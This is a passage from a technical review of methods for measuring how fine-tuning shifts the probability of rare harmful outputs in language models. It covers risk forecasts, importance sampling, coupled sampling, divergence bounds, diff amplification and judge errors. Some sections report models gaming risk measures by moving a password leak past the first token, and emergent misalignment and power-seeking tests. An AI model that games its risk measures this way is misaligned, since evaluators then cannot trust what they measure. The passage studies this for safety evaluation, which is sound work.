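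Most of these experiments approximated the probability of harm by the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a keyword within it. Computing this takes a single run of the model, but it leaves out every other way of giving the same information. Angell and colleagues propose replacing this proxy with their own estimates. They also predicted the worst risk among unseen queries, using the formula 1 − F(τ)^n for the chance that at least one of n queries has a risk above τ, where F(τ) is the share of queries with risk at or below τ. Their prediction matched well, but the unseen set was only a little over twice as large as the evaluation set, so the test involved little extrapolation.

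Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecasts on real user prompts marked as toxic. They defined a prompt's risk as the probability that the response begins with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude below the highest risk among 2,050 other prompts.

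Schwarzer and Niekum separate three sources of error:

- Random variation in the top scores makes a forecast from ten points too high on average.
- Curvature in the tail can push the forecast either way.
- A rare kind of query that is missing from the evaluation set makes the forecast too low.

In one of their experiments, 0.32% of the prompts were attacks optimised against the model. An evaluation set of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing no attacks, while a deployment set of 891 almost always contains some. If the evaluation set contains none, the line describes only the ordinary prompts. A proposal that never produces stories has the same problem, except that it misses a kind of response instead of a kind of query.

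### Training a model to fail predictably

If the common queries contain no information about the rare ones, a different forecaster can't improve the forecast, so Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set, use the evaluation set to forecast the highest risks in the deployment set, and use the squared error of the forecast as the training loss.

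This loss is flawed because a model can also become predictable by becoming worse. In an experiment with a fixed split and no safeguard, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, while the highest probability of leaking a secret password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version of the method therefore applies a query's gradient only when doing so would lower that query's risk.

With this restriction, training reduced the squared error in the password task about 60-fold, compared with less than sixfold for training that only lowered the risk. In a grid world with rare traps, the reduction was 14-fold, no better than the 15-fold reduction from ordinary reward maximisation. A version designed to change the model as little as possible improved the forecasts on 33 of 40 held-out sets of toxic prompts and reduced the total squared error 3.2-fold. Earlier attempts on those prompts had ruined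 the model's replies because the penalty for changing the model applied at the wrong token.

The forecast is differentiable because the line's slope and intercept depend smoothly on the ten highest scores, and each score depends smoothly on θ. When scores are available only from samples, Schwarzer and Niekum multiply a score-function estimate for each task by the sensitivity of the forecast error to that task's score. In the grid world, this method reduced the error 6.5-fold with one sampled run per task and 29.7-fold with sixteen.

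An evaluator could use the same chain rule to estimate how a fine-tuning step changes the forecast. That derivative describes only the forecast line, so it doesn't account for kinds of queries missing from the evaluation set. It also becomes less trustworthy once a developer has trained on it, because a model can lower its measured risk without becoming safer, for example by moving a leak from the first token of a reply to a later one. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in 8,064 longer replies from each version of a 4-billion-parameter model. The original version leaked the password in 388 replies, including 170 where the leak came only after the first token, and the trained version leaked it in none.

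## From a derivative to the effect of a whole fine-tuning run

A derivative describes the effect of an infinitesimal step, but a fine-tuning run moves the parameters a finite distance, from θ₀ to θ₁. An evaluator can estimate the effect of the whole run by integrating the derivative along a path between the two models. An evaluator can also compare the two models directly by reweighting responses from one of them, counting harmful responses from both, or coupling the two samplers so that their noise partly cancels.

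### The path identity

Let θ(t) be a path of models that starts at θ₀ when t = 0 and ends at θ₁ when t = 1. Let S_t(y) be the rate at which the log-probability of response y changes as t increases. The derivative of log p is the average score among harmful responses, so at every point on the path

d/dt log p(θ(t)) = E_t[S_t | A],

where E_t averages over responses from the model θ(t). Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives the log-ratio shift:

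log[p(θ₁)/p(θ₀)] = ∫₀¹ E_t[S_t | A] dt.

*Simulating Normalizing Constants* (Gelman and Meng, 1998) derives this identity for normalizing constants, the numbers that sets of weights are divided by to make them add up to 1. The probability p is such a constant, because dividing π_θ(y) · 1_A(y) by p gives the distribution of harmful responses. Physicists call the method thermodynamic integration and use it to compute differences in free energy.

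Any smooth path works as long as p stays above zero, including a straight line between the two sets of weights, the route that training took, or the blends of logits described earlier. The average score at each point depends on the path, but the integral does not. To estimate the integral without bias, one can draw t uniformly at random between 0 and 1, sample a harmful response from the model θ(t), record its score, and average over many repetitions. Using fixed values of t and the trapezoidal rule instead adds a small error from the spacing.

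In the threshold example, let θ move from 0 to 1.

| θ | Probability p | Average score among harmful samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 3.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.00064 | 3.49 |
| 1 | 0.0033 | 3.02 |

The exact log-ratio shift is 3.49, a 33-fold rise. Averaging the scores at the two ends also gives 3.49, while the derivative at the start predicts 3.96, a 52-fold rise.

The path estimate is precise in this example because harmful samples have similar scores. One harmful sample at each of ten evenly spaced values of θ gives the shift with a standard error of about 0.08. Counting would need about 300 harmful samples from each of the two models to be as precise. But with a thousand routine tokens, each moving as far as X does, the standard error of the path estimate rises to about 10.

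### When one derivative is enough

The derivative at the start predicts the whole shift if the average score among harmful responses stays roughly constant along the path. Its rate of change is

d/dt E_t[S_t | A] = Var(S_t | A) + E_t[∂S_t/∂t | A].

The variance appears because moving along the path shifts probability toward the harmful responses with the highest scores, which raises the average score. The other term is the change in the scores themselves. At θ = 0 in the threshold example, the variance is 0.05 and every score falls at a rate of 1, so the sum is −0.95. Half of that, −0.47, nearly equals the true value of 3.49 minus the predicted 3.96.

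A large variance among the harmful scores is therefore a sign that the derivative may predict the shift poorly. In the earlier example with two tails, where the harmful event also includes X < −3.719, harmful scores are near 4 or −4 and the derivative at θ = 0 is zero. Yet moving θ to 1 raises p from 0.0002 to 0.0033, a shift of 2.80 in log p. Adding the second-order term gives 7.4, which is much too large because the lower tail soon stops contributing as θ increases. Predicting how soon from measurements at θ = 0 would require a much longer expansion.

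### Training that changes direction

A derivative along the first update can also mislead because training does not keep moving in that direction. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, analyse this case. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start and ∇g its matrix of second derivatives. After a short training time t, gradient descent in very small steps has moved the parameters by

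−t · g + (t²/2) · (∇g)g + smaller terms.

If g has a sizeable component in directions that matter for safety, harm begins at once and a first derivative detects it. When that component is almost zero, the first derivative is also close to zero, but the run still bends towards those directions if (∇g)g points into them.

Springer and colleagues prove that in this second case the loss of alignment grows at least like t⁴ early in training. They measure alignment by the average log-probability of a set of ideal responses and assume that the original model is already optimal for them, so the loss starts with zero slope and grows with the square of the displacement, which grows like t². The probability of harm has no such optimum at the original model, so log p usually has a nonzero gradient there, and the same bending would change it like t². Doubling the length of a short run would then multiply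 the shift in log p by four instead of sixteen.

Springer and colleagues measure how much each finished run's weight changes overlap with safety-sensitive directions, which they identify from the scores of safe responses. In two models with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, the overlap separated dangerous datasets from benign ones under full fine-tuning, with one exception. The separation was not clear under LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. The experiments do not test the growth rate, and Springer and colleagues say that measuring the curvature term itself would take too much computation.

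*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that benign fine-tuning changed the model's Fisher information (the average squared score) and concentrated it in late layers. This is another reason derivatives can go out of date, because a direction that hardly mattered at the start may matter later.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, measured average alignment scores on unrelated prompts for saved checkpoints of models fine-tuned on insecure code, and compared them with those of a control model trained on secure code. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the gap stayed near zero until step 8 of 40 and then widened sharply. The timing also depended on the random seed. In Qwen3-235B, the last checkpoint without a significant gap came at step 24 in one run and step 12 in the other. A derivative of the average score at step 0 would have shown neither the later widening nor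 the difference in timing between seeds.

The derivative of log p may still have been nonzero at the start of fine-tuning. Schreiber and Goldstein scored 720 responses per model, and a rise in the probability of a harmful response from 0.0001 to 0.001 would have added, on average, less than one harmful response to a sample of that size.

The same doubt applies to the "safety basin". *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) perturbed the weights of Llama-2-7B-chat in random directions and found a region around the original model where attacks succeeded no more often. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes the basin as having a flat interior and a sharp boundary where safety collapses like a step function. But a smooth change in log p can also look flat and then steep when p is plotted on a linear scale. In the threshold example, p is 0.3% at θ = 1,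 4% at θ = 2, 24% at θ = 3 and 61% at θ = 4. The derivative of log p is largest at θ = 0, where the curve of p looks flattest.

For a real run, the practical answer is to measure the average score among harmful responses at several checkpoints and integrate.

### Reweighting the original model's responses

Write π₀ and π₁ for the original and fine-tuned models' probabilities of a response, and w = π₁/π₀ for their ratio. The importance sampling formula, with the original model as the proposal, gives p(θ₁) = E₀[w · 1_A]. Dividing by p(θ₀) turns this into

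p(θ₁)/p(θ₀) = E₀[w | A],

the average ratio among the original model's harmful responses. An evaluator who has already collected 100 such responses can estimate the shift for any new checkpoint by computing their log-probabilities under it, without generating any text.

This estimate is very precise for small shifts. In the threshold example, a single harmful sample gives p(θ₁)/p(θ₀) to within about 2% when θ moves from 0 to 0.1, and to within about 29% when θ moves from 0 to 1.

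Sampling from the original model can miss harm that it almost never produces. The original model is safer than the model under test whenever fine-tuning has made harmful outputs more likely, unlike the proposals of Angell and colleagues. Suppose the original model gives harmful instructions with probability 0.0001 and harmful stories with probability one in 100 million. Fine-tuning doesn't change the probability of any harmful instructions but raises the probability of harmful stories to 0.0001, so p doubles. A million responses from the original model contain about 100 harmful instructions, all with w = 1, and have a 99% chance of containing no harmful story. In that case, the evaluator would report no change, with a standard error of zero.

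Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, give the number of samples that reweighting needs for a rare event. It is roughly the exponential of the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the target distribution, restricted to the event, from the sampling distribution. For two language models, this number splits into two factors:

N ≈ (1/p(θ₀)) · exp(D),

where D is the divergence of the fine-tuned model's harmful responses from the original model's harmful responses. It takes 1/p(θ₀) responses to find one harmful response, and exp(D) harmful responses to represent the new mix.

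They use the divergence because the variance can overstate the number of samples needed. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) gives a case where the variance of the estimate is infinite but the divergence is finite, so the theorem still applies. The guarantee is weak, however, because the part of the error bound that depends on the sample size N shrinks only as N^(−1/4).

The formula is also reliable only when the logarithms of the weights are close to their average. In the story example, the logarithms take two very different values. The formula gives 500,000 samples, but it takes about 100 million to see even one harmful story.

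Reweighting in the other direction, from the fine-tuned model to the original, would find the stories easily but miss any kind of harm that training had removed. If training adds one kind of harm and removes another, reweighting in either direction misses one of them.

### Separate estimates for each model

Sampling from both models and counting harmful responses avoids the problem of missing kinds of harmful response, but it requires many samples. The errors of the two counts are independent, so the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors (*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, 2025).

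The usual way to choose a sample size is to fix the power, the probability that a test detects a change of a given size. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) introduced such a calculation for comparing language models, and Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, extends it to models that answer the same prompts. The required number of responses per model is

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ² / [p(θ₁) − p(θ₀)]².

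Here 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level and 0.84 to 80% power. The quantity σ² is the variance of the difference between one verdict from each model. For independent samples of a rare event, it is close to p(θ₀) + p(θ₁).

For a rise from 0.0001 to 0.0002, σ² is 0.0003 and the squared difference is 10⁻⁸, so detecting it takes about 235,000 responses per model. The evaluator would then expect about 24 harmful responses from the original model and 47 from the fine-tuned one. Detecting a 10% rise, from 0.0001 to 0.00011, takes about 16.5 million responses per model. Both figures assume a judge that makes no errors. Rarer outputs require more responses, and detecting a doubling from one in a million takes 100 times as many as detecting a doubling from 0.0001.

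Using the same prompts for both models helps less when harm is rare than it does on ordinary benchmarks. Kotawala compared 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard and found that a paired test typically needed less than half as many prompts as an unpaired one, because the models tend to fail on the same questions. When harm is rare, two models seldom both respond harmfully, even to the same risky prompt. If only one prompt in a thousand can elicit harm, with probability 0.1 before training and 0.2 after, sharing prompts lowers σ² by only 13%. If every prompt has the same risk, sharing prompts doesn't lower σ² at all.

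When reweighting works, it needs far fewer responses. If two models have a divergence of 0.01 nats (the unit of divergence for natural logarithms), the logarithms of the weights have a standard deviation of about 0.14. If this also holds among harmful responses, 17 of them are enough to detect a 10% rise, which means about 170,000 responses from the original model instead of 16.5 million from each model. This reduction depends entirely on training not having created a new kind of harm.

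### Coupling the two models

Coupling makes the two models' samples depend on each other without changing either model's distribution of responses. The expected difference between the two verdicts stays the same, and the variance of the difference falls by twice the verdicts' covariance.

The covariance is largest when every prompt and random draw that produces a harmful response from the safer model also produces one from the more harmful model. σ² then equals |p(θ₁) − p(θ₀)|, the probability that the two verdicts differ. Kotawala gives the corresponding limit on the correlation between two yes-or-no outcomes, which is about 0.71 when p doubles. In that case, the best possible coupling reduces the variance from 0.0003 to 0.0001. In general, it reduces the variance by a factor of [p(θ₀) + p(θ₁)]/|p(θ₁) − p(θ₀)|, so it helps most when the shift is small.

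| Change from p = 0.0001 | Responses per model, independent | Responses per model, best possible coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Halving | 471,000 | 157,000 |
| Rise of 10% | 16.5 million | 785,000 |
| Doubling | 235,000 | 78,000 |
| Tenfold rise | 11,000 | 8,700 |

*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) couples two models through common random numbers, using the same Gumbel noise to pick each token in both, as with the branches described earlier. If the models share a vocabulary, this only requires running them with the same random seed and takes no extra compute.

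If a model only chooses between complying and refusing, common random numbers achieve the best possible coupling. Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that, in this case, the model more likely to give an answer gives it whenever the other model does. With more than two possible single-token answers, they prove that variance falls only when the two models are similar enough. On multiple-choice computer science questions, coupling Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters gave the same error with 40% fewer samples. The reduction in samples was up to 75% for more similar models and almost zero for very different ones. Corvelo Benz and colleagues expect fine-tuned versions of one model to be similar enough to benefit.

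As with those branches, shared noise has less effect once two long texts diverge. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring What Matters*, therefore apply maximal coupling to whole responses, which makes the two models give identical text as often as possible:

1. Draw a response from the original model.
2. Use the same response for the fine-tuned model with probability w, or always if w is above 1.
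3. Otherwise, draw responses from the fine-tuned model until one passes a random check that accepts it with probability 1 − 1/w, or never if w is below 1.

The fine-tuned model's responses still follow its own distribution exactly. The two responses differ with probability equal to the total variation distance between the models, which is half the sum of |π₁ − π₀| over all responses. This is the lowest probability any coupling can achieve. The third step may take many draws, but it is needed proportionally less often, so it adds one extra response per pair on average.

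Zhang and colleagues compared three checkpoints of a reinforcement learning run, at steps 10, 50 and 250, with the original 1.5-billion-parameter model. A judge scored responses of up to 768 tokens from 1 to 10. With 16 draws per prompt, common random numbers gave standard errors 0.83 to 0.88 times those of independent sampling, which is equivalent to reaching the same precision with 23% to 32% fewer samples. Maximal coupling gave standard errors 0.72 to 0.77 times those of independent sampling, equivalent to 40% to 49% fewer samples.

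It also reduces the judge's work, because identical responses cancel in the difference and need no score. After duplicate responses had been merged, this removed 60% to 80% of the remaining work for the comparison with step 10. It removed only 6% to 7% for the comparison with step 250, which covers the whole run and is where an evaluator most wants the savings. Measuring the run in stages would not have helped much, since the comparison between steps 50 and 250 saved only 4% to 5%.

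To compare many models, *Fast A/B/n Testing* (Wen, 2026) links them in a tree and maximally couples each one to its neighbour. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a tree of this kind saved slightly more judging but needed a pilot stage to choose the links.

None of these experiments measured a rare harmful event. For a rare event, the reduction in variance depends on how far the two models' harmful responses overlap. If fine-tuning doubles p from 0.0001 to 0.0002, maximal coupling achieves the full threefold reduction when every harmful response becomes twice as probable, or when the old harmful responses stay as probable as before and a new kind adds an equal amount. If fine-tuning instead halves the probability of the old kind to 0.00005 and adds a new kind with probability 0.00015, the verdicts differ with probability 0.0002 and the variance falls only by a factor of 1.5. If the new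 kind replaces the old one completely, coupling does not reduce the variance.

An evaluator who can compute both models' log-probabilities has a further option, which is to pool the responses. Draw N responses from each model, give every harmful response the weight

(π₁ − π₀) / [(π₀ + π₁)/2],

and average over all 2N responses, counting harmless ones as zero. The result is an unbiased estimate of p(θ₁) − p(θ₀). Every weight lies between −2 and 2, so a new kind of harm cannot hide behind a tiny probability under the original model. If every harmful response becomes twice as probable, the variance is a ninth of that of separate counts. If the two models have no harmful responses in common, it is the same as for separate counts.

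### What a small divergence allows

Developers often limit how far fine-tuning can move a model by capping or penalising the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original. Such a limit gives very little protection against harmful changes in the probability of rare events, though Springer and colleagues note that people often interpret it as a safeguard against harmful change.

Sorting responses into harmful and harmless cannot increase the divergence between two models. If D is the divergence of the fine-tuned model from the original, and we write p₀ and p₁ for the two probabilities of harm, then

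p₁ · ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) · ln[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)] ≤ D.

With p₀ = 0.0001 and D = 0.01 nats, the largest p₁ that satisfies this is about 0.0038. A model reaches that limit by making every harmful response 38 times as probable and every harmless one 0.4% less probable. Over a response of 500 tokens, 0.01 nats averages 0.00002 nats per token. If the developer instead measures the divergence of the original model from the fine-tuned one, 0.01 nats allows p₁ to reach 0.0105.

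The average divergence over prompts can be small even when fine-tuning changes the model's behavior greatly on a few of them. Raising the probability of harm on one prompt from 0.0001 to 1 requires a divergence of at least 9.2 nats on that prompt. If this happens on one prompt in a thousand and the rest stay the same, the average divergence can be as low as 0.0092 nats.

### Bounds that hold for every rare event

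The Kullback–Leibler divergence is a poor guide to changes in rare responses because it averages the logarithm of the ratio w over all the fine-tuned model's responses, and rare ones barely affect that average. Rényi divergences depend on E₀[w^α], the average of a power of the ratio, and a higher α gives more weight to responses whose probability rose a lot. Dupuis and colleagues use Rényi divergences to bound the log-ratio shift.

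The upper bound follows from Hölder's inequality, which limits the average of a product. Since p₁ is the average of w · 1_A under the original model, for any α above 1

p₁ ≤ (E₀[w^α])^(1/α) · p₀^(1 − 1/α).

Taking logarithms and subtracting ln p₀ gives

ln(p₁/p₀) ≤ (ln E₀[w^α] − ln p₀) / α.

Minimizing the right-hand side over α gives the tightest bound. A similar bound with negative powers of w limits how far p can fall.

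In the threshold example, moving θ from 0 to δ gives ln E₀[w^α] = δ²α(α − 1)/2, and the best bound is δ · √(−2 ln p₀) − δ²/2. The table compares this bound with the one obtained from the Kullback–Leibler divergence alone.

| θ moves from 0 to | Divergence in nats | Actual rise in p | Rényi bound | Limit from Kullback–Leibler divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 1.48-fold | 1.53-fold | 23-fold |
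| 1 | 0.5 | 33-fold | 44-fold | 860-fold |

The path identity gives the same bound. Dupuis and colleagues' limit on the derivative of log p applies at every point of the path. The limit is 4.29 at θ = 0, and integrating it from 0 to 1 gives 3.79, the logarithm of 44.

The bound depends only on the two models and p₀, so one calculation covers every event with original probability 0.0001, including kinds of harm that nobody has thought to test for. In the threshold example, it covers X < −3.719 as well as X > 3.719. The permitted ratio is larger for rarer events, so a developer has to choose a level of rarity before calculating the bound.

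Long responses weaken the bound because divergence accumulates over tokens. Dupuis and colleagues show that the upper bound on p₁ is just 1 once the Kullback–Leibler divergence exceeds −ln p₀, which is 9.2 nats at p₀ = 0.0001. A divergence of 0.01 nats per token exceeds that threshold within 1,000 tokens. If the verdict depends only on the first 200 tokens, only the divergence over those tokens matters, which would be about 2 nats at this rate.

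The other obstacle is estimating E₀[w^α], which was also a problem for the bound on the derivative. The best α is 4.3 when θ moves to 1 and 43 when it moves to 0.1. A sample that contains none of the rare responses with large ratios gives a bound that is too low.

Letting α grow without limit gives a cruder bound that doesn't involve the average. If no response becomes more than R times as probable, no event does either. A developer could enforce this by capping the probability ratio at each token, but the caps multiply across tokens, as importance weights do. If each token can become at most 1% more probable, a 1,000-token response can still become about 21,000 times as probable, and a factor of 10,000 is enough to take p from 0.0001 to 1.

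## Shifts measured in fine-tuned models, and errors that more samples do not remove

Few studies have measured how fine-tuning changed a probability near 0.0001, because most evaluations draw only a few hundred or thousand responses. Existing measurements mostly concern very large shifts, or harmful outputs that researchers first made common. They also depend on a judge and a set of prompts, and drawing more responses does not reduce the errors from either.

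### Amplifying the difference between two models

Aranguri and McGrath (2025), in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, describe a simple way to reveal what training changed. At each token, they take the logits of the model before and after training and compute

amplified logits = after + α · (after − before),

where α sets the strength of the amplification. Sampling from the amplified logits exaggerates the differences between the two models, including a slightly higher chance of harm. Anthropic devoted a section of its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to this technique, which *Diff Mining* (2026) cites.

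Aranguri and McGrath fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on mixtures of good and bad medical advice, then asked each version an unrelated question about an unhappy marriage. When 5% of the advice was bad, about 1 answer in 10,000 was harmful. Amplification with α = 0.3 raised that rate to about 1 in 30. Across the mixtures, amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times more common.

Another experiment measured how often OLMo 2 1B complied with one harmful request during a reinforcement learning run. The model refused in all 50,000 samples before the run, and still did after 5% of it. It complied once in 300 samples after 30% of the run and once in 100 at the end. With α = 20, the checkpoint at 5% already complied once in 25 samples.

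For that one request, the probability of a harmful output clearly rose over the whole run. The model refused all 50,000 times at the start, which puts the starting probability below 0.00006, so the increase was at least 160-fold. We can't tell from these samples how much the probability changed over the first 5% of the run, because there were no harmful outputs at either the start or the 5% point.

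The zeros also depend on the sampling settings. Aranguri and McGrath used a top-p of 0.95, which keeps only the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. If the opening token of a refusal had a probability of 0.96, every sample would begin with that token, even though up to 4% of responses might begin differently without the cut-off.

Aranguri and McGrath say that amplification helps detect a behaviour but does not measure how often it occurs, because it overestimates the frequency. No single factor would correct the overestimate. In the threshold example, amplification turns a move of θ from 0 to δ into a move from 0 to (1 + α)δ. With δ = 0.1 and α = 20, the amplified rate is about 5%, while the fine-tuned model's true rate is 0.015%. With a threshold of 4.753, δ = 0.149 and the same α, the amplified rate is again about 5%, but the true rate is 0.0002%.

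### From an amplified rate to the true one

To recover the true rate, an evaluator also needs to know how quickly the amplified rate changes with α. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), get this from measurements at several points between a model and a less safe one, the extrapolation described earlier. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, need judged responses at only one point. They study fine-tuning that makes failures rarer, and their method works as follows:

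1. Reverse the change that fine-tuning made to the logits and amplify it, so that failures become common.
2. Choose the strength of the amplification from the divergence between the amplified and original models, which requires no judge.
3. Draw 1,024 responses at that strength, count the failures and average their scores along the amplification path.
4. Extend a straight line for log p back to the original model and on to the fine-tuned one.

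The average score among failures is the derivative of log p, so it gives the slope of the line without a second measurement. The original and fine-tuned models lie one unit apart on this path, so the estimated log-ratio shift is minus the slope, and an error in the count of failures cancels.

Reichherzer and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-8B writing short pieces of code. One of the failures they studied was comparing two secret tokens with a plain equality test, whose running time can leak information. A parser or a set of executable tests identifies the failures, so judge error has little effect. They estimated 41 probabilities, some as low as a few in 100,000, and 37 of the estimates were within a factor of three of the rates found by direct counting.

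Four of the tasks have direct counts of failures at an earlier and a later checkpoint of the same fine-tuning run, so they are rare examples of measured shifts at these probabilities. The intervals in the table are based on these counts, which range from 18 to 148 failures per checkpoint. Each task is labeled with the number of a known type of software weakness.

| Task | p, earlier checkpoint | p, later checkpoint | Fall by direct count (95% interval) | Fall by ALE |
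|---|---|---|---|---|
| 347 | 0.014 | 0.0011 | 13-fold (8 to 20) | 11-fold |
| 329 | 0.0039 | 0.00012 | 33-fold (18 to 60) | 125-fold |
| 326 | 0.0072 | 0.00009 | 80-fold (46 to 140) | 52-fold |
| 400 | 0.029 | 0.00019 | 150-fold (100 to 230) | 94-fold |

The direct counts are precise enough to detect all four falls. ALE gets the direction and rough size right from far fewer judged responses, but its estimate for task 329 is off by a factor of almost four, so it can't reliably detect a doubling. Some error is likely, because log p can curve along the path, as it does in the threshold example, and a slope from the amplified model would then understate the shift. ALE understated three of the four falls.

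Reichherzer and colleagues also reweighted the same amplified responses by importance sampling. For the later checkpoint of task 329, the estimate was 77 times too low because the amplified failures included none of the failing programs found in the direct count, the same problem as the missing stories in the earlier example.

### Null tests and known doses

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calibrates a behavioural test. A null test first compares two samples from the same model, which should differ only by chance. Kaplan then fine-tunes the model on known amounts of harmful data to see how much is needed to change the test's result, and reports the smallest shift that the test would detect 80% of the time.

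The main test has 30 questions about whether the model would take resources or powers beyond what its task needs. Each question has six wordings, and the model answers each wording twice. Another language model classifies the answers. Kaplan ran the null test on 40 combinations of model and settings, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two of them, the number expected by chance. The smallest detectable shift was about 3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B when it reasoned before answering. It was 6.5 to 11 points for the same model without reasoning and for Llama 3.1 8B, whose answers varied more.

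To create the known doses, Kaplan fine-tuned the models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share that had subtly harmful answers. The table gives the change in the share of aligned answers, in percentage points, relative to the same model fine-tuned only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, with reasoning | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
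| Qwen, without reasoning | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

The data are enough to detect a shift at doses of 50% and above without reasoning, but only at 90% and above with it. At a dose of 75%, the same weights look unchanged with reasoning and 30 points worse without it. Even 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the shift at that dose from 21 points to 5, although the software usually cut the reasoning off before the model had finished.

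Kaplan discusses several explanations for this. The training examples contained no reasoning, so fine-tuning may mainly have changed how the model answers without reasoning. Reasoning may also restore some of the effect of the earlier safety training. In either case, p depends on the reasoning setting as well as the weights, so drawing a million more responses with reasoning on would not reveal the shift that appears with reasoning off.

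A null test that compares two samples from one server would not detect differences between servers. The unmodified Qwen's readings differed by up to 3 points between server instances, so an evaluator who runs the original model on one machine and the fine-tuned model on another could mistake this difference for an effect of training.

With a resolution of 3 percentage points, this test would probably miss a hundredfold rise in the rate of a rare harm from 0.01% to 1%. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model. In Kaplan's data, correlation between different wordings of a question raised the variance up to threefold, which could raise the requirement to about 12,000 replies.

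Dickson's *The devil in the details* (2025) reports rates in this range. By Kaplan's account, Dickson fine-tuned nine open models on insecure code and found misaligned answers 0.68% of the time, against 0.07% for the same models without the fine-tuning, nearly a tenfold rise, or a log-ratio shift of about 2.3. About 1,600 independent responses from each group are enough to detect a difference of this size, so results pooled over nine models can plausibly detect it. Kaplan is more doubtful about results for a single model. A widely used test of this kind has only eight questions, and many answers to the same eight are weak evidence of how a model would answer other questions.

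### Signals inside the model

*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) looks for harmful fine-tuning without generating any text. The method runs the original and fine-tuned models on 10 to 30 prompts and takes the difference between their internal activations at one layer. It then uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into separate features, to filter out the features that mostly reflect style, and takes the size of what remains as the score.

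In Qwen2.5-0.5B, this score separated fine-tuning on 1% harmful medical advice from clean fine-tuning almost perfectly. It was less reliable for SmolLM2-1.7B and for LoRA with very small added matrices, where it ranked a contaminated case above a clean one about 82% to 86% of the time.

Parekh states that harmful behaviour does not appear in generated text until the harmful share of the training data exceeds 7.5%. The evidence comes from a test that uses amplified sampling on 30 prompts and records a signal only if more than 5% of the answers are harmful. With one answer per prompt, that means at least two harmful answers, and a model that answered harmfully 2% of the time would fall short 88% of the time. The test therefore cannot distinguish a probability of zero from 0.0001, or even from 0.01. In Aranguri and McGrath's experiment, a model trained on 5% bad advice did produce harmful answers,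 at a rate of about 1 in 10,000.

The CANARY score also has no known conversion into a probability. Parekh found no signal from two kinds of harmless fine-tuning, but Kaplan's results with a different internal measure are a reason for caution. Fine-tuning Qwen on correct medical advice moved an internal measure of power-seeking about twice as far as adding harmful content then did, yet the model's answers did not become less aligned. An internal change can show that a model needs closer testing, but the evaluator still has to estimate p from the model's outputs.

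### A judge that flags harmless responses

Let r be the judge's sensitivity, the share of harmful responses that it flags, and f its false-positive rate, the share of harmless responses that it flags by mistake. The probability that it flags a response is then

r · p + f · (1 − p) = f + (r − f) · p.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the same formula for judges that mark answers as correct or incorrect.

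When harm is rare, f matters much more than r. Suppose fine-tuning doubles p from 0.0001 to 0.0002, and the judge catches every harmful response but wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000. It then flags 0.0011 of the original model's responses and 0.0012 of the fine-tuned model's. The difference between the models is still about 0.0001, but the variance of its estimate is nearly eight times larger. By the earlier power calculation, detecting the doubling takes about 1.8 million responses per model instead of 235,000.

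| Judge | Flagged before | Flagged after | Apparent rise | Responses per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 2-fold | 235,000 |
| Misses 20% of harmful responses | 0.00008 | 0.00016 | 2-fold | 294,000 |
| Wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0003 | 1.5-fold | 392,000 |
| Wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 | 0.0011 | 0.0012 | 1.09-fold | 1.8 million |

Even with 1.8 million responses, the evaluator would detect a rise but estimate it at 9% instead of 100%. When Kaplan's classifier scored the same 600 replies twice, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. That consistency is ample for measuring shifts of several percentage points, but the 1.5% of labels that changed is 150 times a p of 0.0001.

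*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects for these errors with human-labelled responses. The evaluator estimates r and f from them and solves the formula for p, giving p = (flagged share − f)/(r − f). *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same relationship to test whether a failure rate is below a limit. With r = 0.9 and f = 0.001, a limit of 0.0001 on p becomes a limit of 0.00109 on the flagged share. A model with no harmful responses would have a flagged share of 0.001, so a 9% error in f is enough to change the test's result.

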